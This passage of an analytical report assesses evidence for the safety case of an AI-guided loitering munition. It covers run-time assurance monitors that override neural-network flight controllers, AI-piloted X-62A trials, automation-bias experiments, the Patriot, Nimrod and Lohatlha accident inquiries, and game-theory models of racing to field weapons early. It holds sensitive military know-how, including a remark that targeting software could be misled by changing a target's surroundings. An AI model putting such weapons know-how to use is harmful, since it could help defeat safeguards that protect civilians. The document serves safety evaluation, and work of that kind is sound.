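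The largest gap in the public evidence concerns camouflage and decoys. There appears to be no published controlled trial of how well a current weapon's recognition software works against either, so the munition's makers would have to produce this evidence themselves. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists sensitivity to the sensor, the resolution, the viewing angle and the difference between simulated and real images, all of which can hurt performance without any enemy effort. If the software relies on a target's surroundings, an enemy could also try to mislead it by changing them.

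Synthetic images are an inexpensive way to add variety, but the published tests are small. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 200 images of simulated desert scenes to test general-purpose AI models on vehicles they were not specially trained to recognise. Even a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 1.5 per cent, and only for that simulated desert.

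### How a simple controller can overrule a complex one

Engineers usually cannot prove that a large neural network will keep an aircraft within its limits. Run-time assurance adds a simpler controller, which engineers can verify, to monitor the flight and take over when the network brings the aircraft close to a limit. Some military jets already have a similar system to stop pilots from flying into the ground. It predicts the flight path, and if it detects a coming collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

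The difficulty is timing. A controller that steps in too early makes the aircraft useless, and one that steps in too late cannot save it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that continually predicts what would happen if it started an escape manoeuvre now. In their tests the manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Let x be the aircraft's present state and φ(t, x) its predicted state after t seconds of the manoeuvre, which has T seconds to succeed. The function h is zero or more while the aircraft is within its limits, and h_b is zero or more when the manoeuvre has brought it to a safe condition. The margin is then

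h_I(x) = min{ the lowest value of h(φ(t, x)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, h_b(φ(T, x)) }

As long as this margin is zero or positive, the aircraft can still escape without crossing a limit. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails mixes more of the escape command into the pilot's command. A number λ sets the mixture, from 0 (the pilot has full control) to 1 (Guardrails has full control).

The same calculation would work for the claim that the munition stays inside its box, since the munition could turn back before reaching the edge. It would also show how late in a dive the operator's stop button still works, because after a certain point the munition can no longer pull out.

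The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that outside software can fly. A human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. Guardrails completed all 14 test scenarios over five flights. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between the two limits.

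The g-force limit held less exactly. In the mathematical model, the aircraft's response could not overshoot, so restricting the commands guaranteed that the aircraft would stay within the limit. The real jet responded with a slight delay and exceeded the limit by fractions of a g. This did no harm, but it shows that the proof for the model did not fully apply to the jet. The munition's makers would need a safety margin larger than the errors they find in flight.

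Fourteen successes would also rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, even if they were independent trials of the same task. The case for a monitor like this therefore depends mainly on the mathematics and on checks of the model. The flights serve as a check that nothing important is missing.

These flights tested Guardrails with a human pilot. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), used a related safety system to supervise a neural network flying a simulated X-62A.

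A monitor can enforce only the limits it can measure. Neither the monitor nor the circuit that disarms the warhead after thirty minutes would stop an attack on a tractor in the middle of the box. Run-time assurance therefore provides good evidence for the claim about the box but almost none for the claim about recognition.

### What the X-62A trials show about AI pilots

AI also controlled the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, counts 21 test flights in the dogfighting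 programme. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, all 21 took place before the dogfights began, so the total may be higher.

Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could disconnect the AI, but they never had to during the dogfights. This result is limited because the official accounts omit the number of interventions on earlier flights and how often the aircraft's automatic "safety trips" cut in. If the trips dealt with a problem first, the pilot would have had no reason to act. Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the trips protect the aircraft very well and that the school rated every test as low risk, no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight.

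The trials are therefore good evidence that trips and safety pilots can make it safe to test unproven AI, but much weaker evidence that the AI would be safe without them. A safety case for an uncrewed weapon would need the number of trips per flight hour, the reason for each trip and what the AI was about to do at the time.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. An official at Edwards said that engineers could update an AI agent and fly it again within hours. This is a good way to improve software, but it means the 21 flights are not a combined test record for any one version.

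Comparisons between simulation and flight would be especially useful because the AI had learned to dogfight in billions of simulated runs. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reports no major problems in the first flights, but some differences from the simulated results. DARPA did not publish the size of those differences, so outsiders cannot judge how far to trust the simulations. DefenseScoop also could not find out who won the dogfights for its article *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), and the programme's manager later said the result was classified.

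In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot objected that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face contested conditions or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed the first objection in April 2026, when AI agents flew the X-62A towards a crewed T-38 training jet using live data from an infrared sensor. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports Lockheed Martin's figures of 27 completed intercepts in eight flights. The announcements do not give the number of attempts needed to calculate a success rate, and they do not mention jamming or a target that tried to escape.

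A second programme that month tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler does not say how often the rules had to intervene, either. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that other modified F-16s had begun autonomy tests with pilots aboard by July.

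Tests of the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet, are more relevant to the munition because there is no pilot aboard to take over. Slides from MIT PSAS (2024), a safety research group, describe three layers of protection. Engineers trained the neural network in simulation to stay within its limits, restricted the commands it could give, and added automatic cutoffs that switched it off if the aircraft flew too fast, too high or too low. The munition could use all three, but it would still need a safe course of action after the network is switched off.

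Piloted tests rely on precautions that such a weapon would not have. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a formation flight test with a neural network in control. The test could take place only in clear weather and within set altitudes. If anything unforeseen happened, the pilots of both aircraft would take control and end the test. The munition would have to handle unforeseen events as part of its normal use.

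### Whether operators catch a machine's mistakes

An operator's approval safeguards against a recognition error only if the operator notices the error. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies "automation bias", and the tendency to reject its advice even when it is good "algorithm aversion".

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each volunteer had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the volunteer then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change the answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those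 with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The switching rates don't measure how often people accepted a machine's mistake, because they include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one. The volunteers also got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so following advice would often have been sensible. The study gives better evidence of how attitudes to AI vary with experience than of how well an operator would supervise a weapon.

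Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public group.

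These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. The estimates rise to 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public in rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and background in AI. The cadets still did clearly better. Their training may be the reason, but the study cannot separate its effect from other differences between West Point cadets and the public.

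Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as algorithm aversion. This figure probably includes rounds in which people had the right answer from the start and kept it when the AI agreed, because the number of rounds in the analysis roughly equals all the easier rounds with AI advice. If so, true aversion was much less common.

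In the earlier example, the software picked out 19 targets and about 10 other objects. Suppose the munition needed the operator's approval for each attack, and the operator approved all the real targets. An operator who also accepted 8.3 per cent of the mistakes would let through about 0.8 wrong attacks for every 19 right ones, or 4 per cent of the total. At 18.2 per cent, the share would be almost 9 per cent. Both shares are far below the 34 per cent without approval, but still above 1 in 100.

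Real operators could do worse than this. The volunteers judged each aircraft before they received any advice, whereas the munition's operator would see the picture and the software's verdict together. The experiment also does not count cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake, because nobody changed an answer, but those cases are just as deadly for the farmer on the tractor. The cadets also could not make errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. These errors are the main risk when the munition has a high score and attacks without requesting approval.

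What people are told about a system's testing also affects their behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the description is true. But if an army fields a prototype early and tells its crews that it is fully tested, the same habit will lead them to trust it too much.

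Serving personnel may instead be averse to using an algorithm when civilians are at risk. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of an AI tool that helps officers choose targets. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reports that the paper's two experiments, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, found strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Features that explained the tool's output reduced the aversion. One of the researchers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers.

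This study, which used a large military sample and a realistic tool, is the best public evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. But willingness to approve a strike is different from skill at spotting a bad one, since an officer could reject many of the tool's suggestions and still approve the wrong ones. Explanations that make officers more willing to follow the tool would help only if the officers accepted more good suggestions without accepting more bad ones.

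### What personnel say about trust

Surveys can show whether soldiers are likely to over-trust a weapon before they use it. The West Point study also asked cadets for their views on AI. Cadets who disagreed that AI was more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while in the comparison group those who agreed led by 27 points. Cadets were also more enthusiastic about the benefits of AI and more worried about its dangers than the comparison group.

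The sampling was reasonable for a study of cadets, since the researchers invited everyone on a compulsory course and 44.6 per cent took part. But the sample does not represent the army, where sergeants, reservists and tired conscripts are more likely than cadets to operate a cheap munition. Some of the difference between the cadets and the comparison group may also come from timing, because the comparison group answered in 2022 and the cadets answered in 2025, after chatbots had become common. No comparable public survey of weapons testers appears to exist, although testers would know more than anyone about whether a prototype is ready.

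### From screens and test ranges to combat

Volunteers at a screen know that they are in an experiment, and nobody dies if they are wrong. The AI's advice in the aircraft task was also wrong about half the time, whereas a munition good enough to field might go days without a mistake. A 2016 review of automation research, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Better recognition software could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Patriot missile crews, whose fatal errors in 2003 involved this kind of reliance on automation, had far more training than a survey volunteer.

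Test ranges are also less demanding than combat, and even careful studies often include few live tests. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), on a camera system that helps drones avoid each other, describes two real flights for each configuration. Two flights without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

Secrecy makes the public evidence hard to assess. Armed forces may run large classified trials with decoys, jamming and experienced crews, and the results could be much better or much worse than the published ones. Official announcements also tend to report completed intercepts and record flights more often than failed tests. An assessor with the right clearance should ask for the unpublished results, including the failures, before relying on the published ones.

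The munition's makers could test their operators directly, perhaps during the acceptance trials of a purchased prototype. They would use real crews, the real controls and recorded flights, and hide false targets among the genuine ones at a realistic rate. If 1 prompt in 20 were false, the crews together would need to judge almost 6,000 prompts and reject all 299 false ones to support a claim that operators miss fewer than 1 in 100 false prompts. This would take a company of soldiers a few weeks and require no live warheads.

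## What accident investigations found

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries faced a similar test with live missiles and twice shot down friendly aircraft. Investigators of such accidents can question crews who were under fire and examine flight recorders and wreckage, evidence that experiments lack. None of the accidents described here involved a munition that searches for tanks, but several claims in the munition's safety case closely match claims about the equipment that failed.

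### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system with a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, making it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in US terminology.

On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. An electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge got no reply. The crew had about a minute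 to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The summary does not make clear which mode the battery was in.

The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors:

| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to prevent an attack on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
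| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little emphasis on false alarms |
| Battery working alone | Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture |
| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about |
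| Routes and airspace control | The return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
| Instructions | Guidance to aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading |

Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. In safety-case terms, the claim that the system could tell targets from non-targets failed, and this was a failure of validation. The software seems to have applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria did not fit a war in which the likely Iraqi missiles were known and the sky was full of coalition aircraft. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter. The munition would have the same weakness if its software's description of "tank" were broad enough to include some harvesters.

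IFF was also a weaker safeguard than it appeared, because it was not an independent check on the software's conclusion. The software used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so a single fault in the Tornado both removed the evidence that it was friendly and made it look more like a threat.

The last three factors in the table were outside the Patriot system. A safety case for Patriot alone would have had to assume that friendly aircraft answer challenges and keep to sensible routes. Someone would then have had to check those assumptions with the people who maintained the aircraft and planned the routes.

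### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

On 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed public explanation. John Hawley, an army psychologist, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the army's later study of what went wrong.

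After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look at each target before the system fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

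The accident began with a false track, but the claim that operators understand the weapon and can stop it also failed. Commanders had added a safeguard that made an order to prepare work as an order to fire, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The safeguard did not change the software, but it changed how the system responded to a familiar command, which is a good reason to retest a weapon after changes to procedure as well as code. The two accidents were less than two weeks apart, which left little time to test the new arrangement thoroughly.

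An army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what their training and commanders taught them.

The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came, because they often arrive too quickly for anyone to obtain permission.

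### What the army knew about Patriot before the war

The army had fielded Patriot in 1984, so it was no longer a prototype in 2003. It came with guidance not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, the engagement rules for that mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its software handled ambiguous situations badly.

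In the 1991 Gulf War, the army needed the speed of automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the mode's apparent success encouraged wider trust in it. Anecdotal reports described near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that warned against relying on automatic mode, but the army reduced its crews' training and experience. Later operational tests produced some of the kinds of incident that occurred in 2003.

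Hawley has an obvious interest in saying that his warning was ignored, but other investigators support important parts of his account. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Its task force was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. It also found that crews learned to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war involved nine ballistic missiles and 41,000 coalition sorties.

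Patriot engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes, even though there was only one mistaken engagement for every 20,500 sorties. Mistakes made up a large share of engagements because real targets were rare, as they would be for the munition over farmland.

By the zero-failure formula, it would take about 61,400 sorties without a mistaken engagement to show that the rate of mistaken engagements was below 1 in 20,500 sorties. That is one and a half times as many sorties as coalition aircraft flew in the entire war, so no realistic test programme could have measured the risk. But exercises did reveal how an accident might happen. Hawley similarly says that specialists can predict what kinds of error people will make with automated systems but are very poor at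 predicting when or how often.

The army afterwards added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews must be able to question the software, but doubts that people can stay alert through hours when nothing happens and then grasp a situation within a minute. In 2017 he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. The munition's makers should therefore include unscripted events in their operator trials, because crews may do well on rehearsed failures only by remembering the drill.

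Hawley also criticises the timing of tests. Most serious evaluation takes place just before a formal review, when little money or time remains to change the design. Problems between operators and automation are often easier to find once a prototype exists, which is an argument for giving soldiers prototypes early, in trials where their mistakes don't kill anyone and designers can still change the design in response.

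### Nimrod and a safety case that passed every hand

The fullest study of a military safety case is *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes of the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, a crewed reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and met a hot-air duct, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. Designers had fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could study it, and BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business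 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The exact source of the fuel is uncertain, but Haddon-Cave had no doubt about the source of ignition. He based his criticism of the safety case more on documents and interviews than on wreckage.

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how all three organisations missed the fatal hazard.

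The hazard list included the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

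The Nimrod safety case was therefore wrong to claim that the hazards had been identified and dealt with. Listing hazard H73 gave no protection because nobody analysed it properly, and its later rating made an open question look settled. A reviewer of the munition's safety case could guard against this by asking how many hazards remain open and reading why each of the others was closed. This would take a day or two, and it would have exposed much of the problem with Nimrod.

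Those involved tended to assume that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But crews and engineers had seen fuel leaks since the 1970s, and in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call". People gave too much weight to the long record without disaster, and came to see leaks that caused no fire as normal.

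*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a lecture to nuclear engineers, described wider faults in military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices, sometimes without ever having seen the equipment. Minor hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked procedures without asking whether the argument was sound. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrods at RAF Kinloss knew that their aircraft had a safety case.

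Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had already heard similar complaints in his Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry, which began to report in 2001. One witness said that auditors checked paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, give front-line staff a major role and rename them "Risk Cases", so that writers would no longer start by assuming the system is safe. Writing the case in-house would work only partly for the munition, because its makers hold the training data and know the software best. Soldiers and range staff could still list the hazards they expect before seeing the company's list, which would make omissions easier to spot.

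The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave (2009). The military manual for aircraft safety cases, *MASSC*, keeps the old name but reflects some of the lessons. It describes as unrealistic any claim that an aircraft is safe for every use in every environment, and it requires a new review of the argument when the aircraft is used for a new kind of operation.

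### Pressure on the Nimrod team

*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, traces the poor work to the ministry's finances and reorganisations. The logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. It was also restructured repeatedly, and several posts and audits devoted to airworthiness disappeared. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for Nimrod flights. Others described the project team leader's job as "awesome" in scope, and he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a layer of supervision above him.

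Inspectors warned in July 1998 that the Nimrod force was trying to sustain its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave concluded that organisational pressure was a significant cause of the accident but did not excuse the individuals. The evidence for this is fairly good. His interviews and documents show that managers focused on savings, and he found similar faults in other military safety cases, so a few careless people on one project are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, the review did not compare matched teams under more and less pressure, so it cannot show how much better the Nimrod safety case would have been with a secure budget.

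The pressure also differed from a race to field a new weapon, because Nimrod had been in service since 1969 and delays to its replacement added to the danger. If the replacement had arrived on time, XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006. Slower procurement can leave soldiers with old equipment whose risks are growing, so an assessment of a new weapon's risks should compare them with the risks of keeping the old equipment.

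### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, a South African anti-aircraft gun, a computerised twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon, killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Lohatlha training centre. Technicians had just finished repairing the gun, which was one of eight standing 20 metres apart in a line, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). It swung 90 degrees to the left, so that it pointed down the line, and fired.

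Early reports were unreliable. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) described a gun that sprayed hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. But the defence minister later told parliament that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds.

A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between the hand motor's selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota* that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Inspectors examined the army's 48 guns and found sheared pins in ten. The board recommended a redesign and a new operational test before the army accepted the guns again.

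The board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence. Richard Young, a defence technology executive, disputed the finding on negligence because the available information suggested to him that the gun's end-stops were missing. These should have kept the gun within its permitted arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power. The board's finding and Young's objection are partly compatible, since a broken pin could have made the gun swing and the lack of end-stops could have let it keep turning.

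MountainRunner's *Robot kills 9, injuries 14*, a blog post from shortly after the accident, quotes a suspicion that yearly funding had led to shortcuts in the qualification of the gun's upgrades. The announced findings neither confirm nor refute this allegation. The full report might settle the matter. A later defence minister confirmed that it was complete, but in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* an opposition party was still demanding its publication.

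Nothing in the official findings suggests that software chose the soldiers as targets, so the accident provides little evidence about autonomous targeting. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is a disputed case of AI-supported targeting, so it is not an established autonomous-weapon failure either.

The South African gun is still relevant to the claim that engagements stay inside a set area. A gun's permitted arc serves the same purpose as the munition's box on the map, and a mechanical break can push the weapon past a limit that the software applies correctly. The unreported pin failure also undermined the claim that somebody monitors the weapon in service. If another army's munition dives at a harvester because of a worn part, the British or American user needs to hear about it, and a contract could require the manufacturer to report it.

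### Accident rates and hindsight

Investigators usually start with an accident and work backwards, so their reports contain little information about how often similar equipment works safely. The Ministry of Defence holds service inquiries after incidents that cause death or serious injury. Its published list also includes an accident to a Watchkeeper drone at Boscombe Down, but a near miss is less likely to get the same attention. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, covers the Patriot accidents and attacks on three airliners: Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Comparing disasters can reveal recurring problems between crews and machines, but not how often other crews avoid them.

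Patriot is unusual because the number of coalition sorties is public. Even so, two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties are consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700. This calculation treats the sorties as independent and equally risky, which they were not. An aircraft far from any battery was in no danger, while one descending towards a base behind a battery was at much greater risk. The South African inspection found sheared pins in about a fifth of the guns, but this is the rate of a defect, not of fatal accidents, and most guns with the defect had apparently not killed anyone.

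Secrecy adds to the difficulty. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, and its public summary says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. The RAF board praised American co-operation over the Tornado, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists difficulty in getting American technical data in a usable format as one reason the investigation took 12 months. Outside researchers, who have less access than a close ally, will often have only a summary to work with.

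Knowing the outcome can also make old warnings look more decisive than they were. The 1998 Nimrod warning and Hawley's 1992 paper stand out because accidents followed. Military archives probably contain many warnings about equipment that never failed. To measure how well such warnings predict accidents, researchers would have to collect them before knowing what happened, then follow all the equipment, including equipment nobody had warned about. The inquiries are still strong evidence that officials had enough information to investigate further, and an investigation would have been justified even if the aircraft had never crashed.

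### Skipped evaluation, poor evaluation and haste

The Nimrod safety case had the main parts of a proper evaluation: a hazard list, a contractor, an adviser and formal approval. But the people involved did the work badly, and another signature from someone who had not read the reports would not have helped. The American senior reviews could fail in the same way if officials confirmed that test results existed without examining them.

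Exercises and operational tests had exposed important weaknesses in Patriot, and the army did not act on the results. The remedy is a rule that a known defect stops the weapon, or restricts its use, until somebody fixes it. The evidence about the South African gun is too thin to tell whether its original evaluation was poor, incomplete or unable to reveal a pin that would shear years later. None of these inquiries established that officials had skipped a whole evaluation to field a weapon sooner, so they are weak evidence about what waivers do.

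The evidence that haste caused these accidents is mixed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had rushed its work and cut corners, although the safety case as a whole took nearly four years. Patriot had been in service for 19 years by 2003, but the battery that shot down the Tornado was in action before its communications equipment had arrived. The board judged that a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. This is the clearest link between wartime urgency and an accident in these inquiries. However, the missing equipment was one of eight factors, and the board could not say whether the crew would have held fire with it.

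## Models of why rivals field weapons early

An accident inquiry can show that a weapon was not ready, but it seldom explains why a government accepted the risk. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, offers one explanation. Two governments can both field a weapon early even though each would prefer that both waited.

### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have each built a prototype loitering munition and must choose between fielding it now and finishing the tests. If one fields it while the other waits, the first gains 10 points of military advantage and the other loses 10. If both field it, neither gains an advantage. A state that fields early also loses 6 points for the extra harm it expects from accidents because it didn't finish testing. The table gives state A's result first and state B's second.

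| | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| A fields early | 4, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by fielding early and 0 by waiting. If B fields early, A gets −6 by also fielding early and −10 by waiting. So A does better by fielding early whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with −6, although both would get 0 if they waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

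Let G be the gain from leading, L the loss from falling behind, and c the harm from accidents caused by early fielding. A state does better to field early when c is less than G if its rival waits, or less than L if its rival also fields early. In this example G and L are both 10, so both states field early if c is below 10 and wait if it is above 10.

If the gain is 10, the loss is 14 and the accident cost is 12, a state that fields early against a waiting rival gets −2, so it prefers to wait and get 0. Against a rival that fields early, it gets −12 by fielding and −14 by waiting, so it fields. Each state now waits if it expects the other to wait. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar view of the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma".

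How much trust a state needs follows from the same numbers. Waiting is the better choice if the probability that the rival will wait is above

(L − c) / (L − G)

which here is 50 per cent. If the accident cost were 11, the state would need to be 75 per cent sure, and at 13 only 25 per cent. A government can therefore influence its rival's decision by giving it good reason to believe that its own tests will continue, for instance by letting observers watch them.

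In the second game, suppose engineers improve the prototype and reduce accident losses from 12 to 9. Each state now does better by fielding the munition early, whatever its rival does, so both field it and end at −9, although before the improvement they could both have waited and had 0. Partial safety improvements can therefore bring fielding forward instead of reducing accidents, which is a reason to keep the test requirements when a prototype gets better.

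Officials also have to decide how heavily to count harm from accidents. After 600 clean flights, the munition could still cause 25 unintended engagements in 5,000 launches, compared with 5 if it met its target of 1 in 1,000. If officials plan on the 20 extra engagements and count each as a loss of 0.3 points, the total loss is 6, and in the first game they field the munition. If they count each as 0.6 points, the total is 12 and they wait. A government that gives little weight to harm to foreign farmers will field early in cases where the farmers would want it to wait.

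### Shared disasters and private accidents

Researchers have built more detailed models of technology races, mostly about advanced AI. These models concern powerful technologies in general and do not represent weapon testing.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes the game closest to the worked example. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of an AI that could replace human thought in most tasks. Acceleration improves a country's chance of being first but does not guarantee it. Suppose first place is worth 20, second place is worth 0, and acceleration raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent. Acceleration is then worth 6, and each country accelerates whatever the other does if the expected harm from the added danger is below 6. The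 value of skipping trials of the munition likewise depends on how much it raises the chance of being first. If the rival is three years behind, skipping six months of trials does little to secure the lead.

In the RAND game, both countries face the danger if either accelerates. Once one has accelerated, the other cannot avoid the danger by holding back, and mutual acceleration remains stable however great the danger is. The munition's accidents would mainly harm the army that uses it and people in the area it searches. A state can avoid its own accidents by waiting, so if they would do it enough harm, it will wait even if its rival doesn't. This is a good reason to expect more restraint over an unreliable munition than these models predict for advanced AI.

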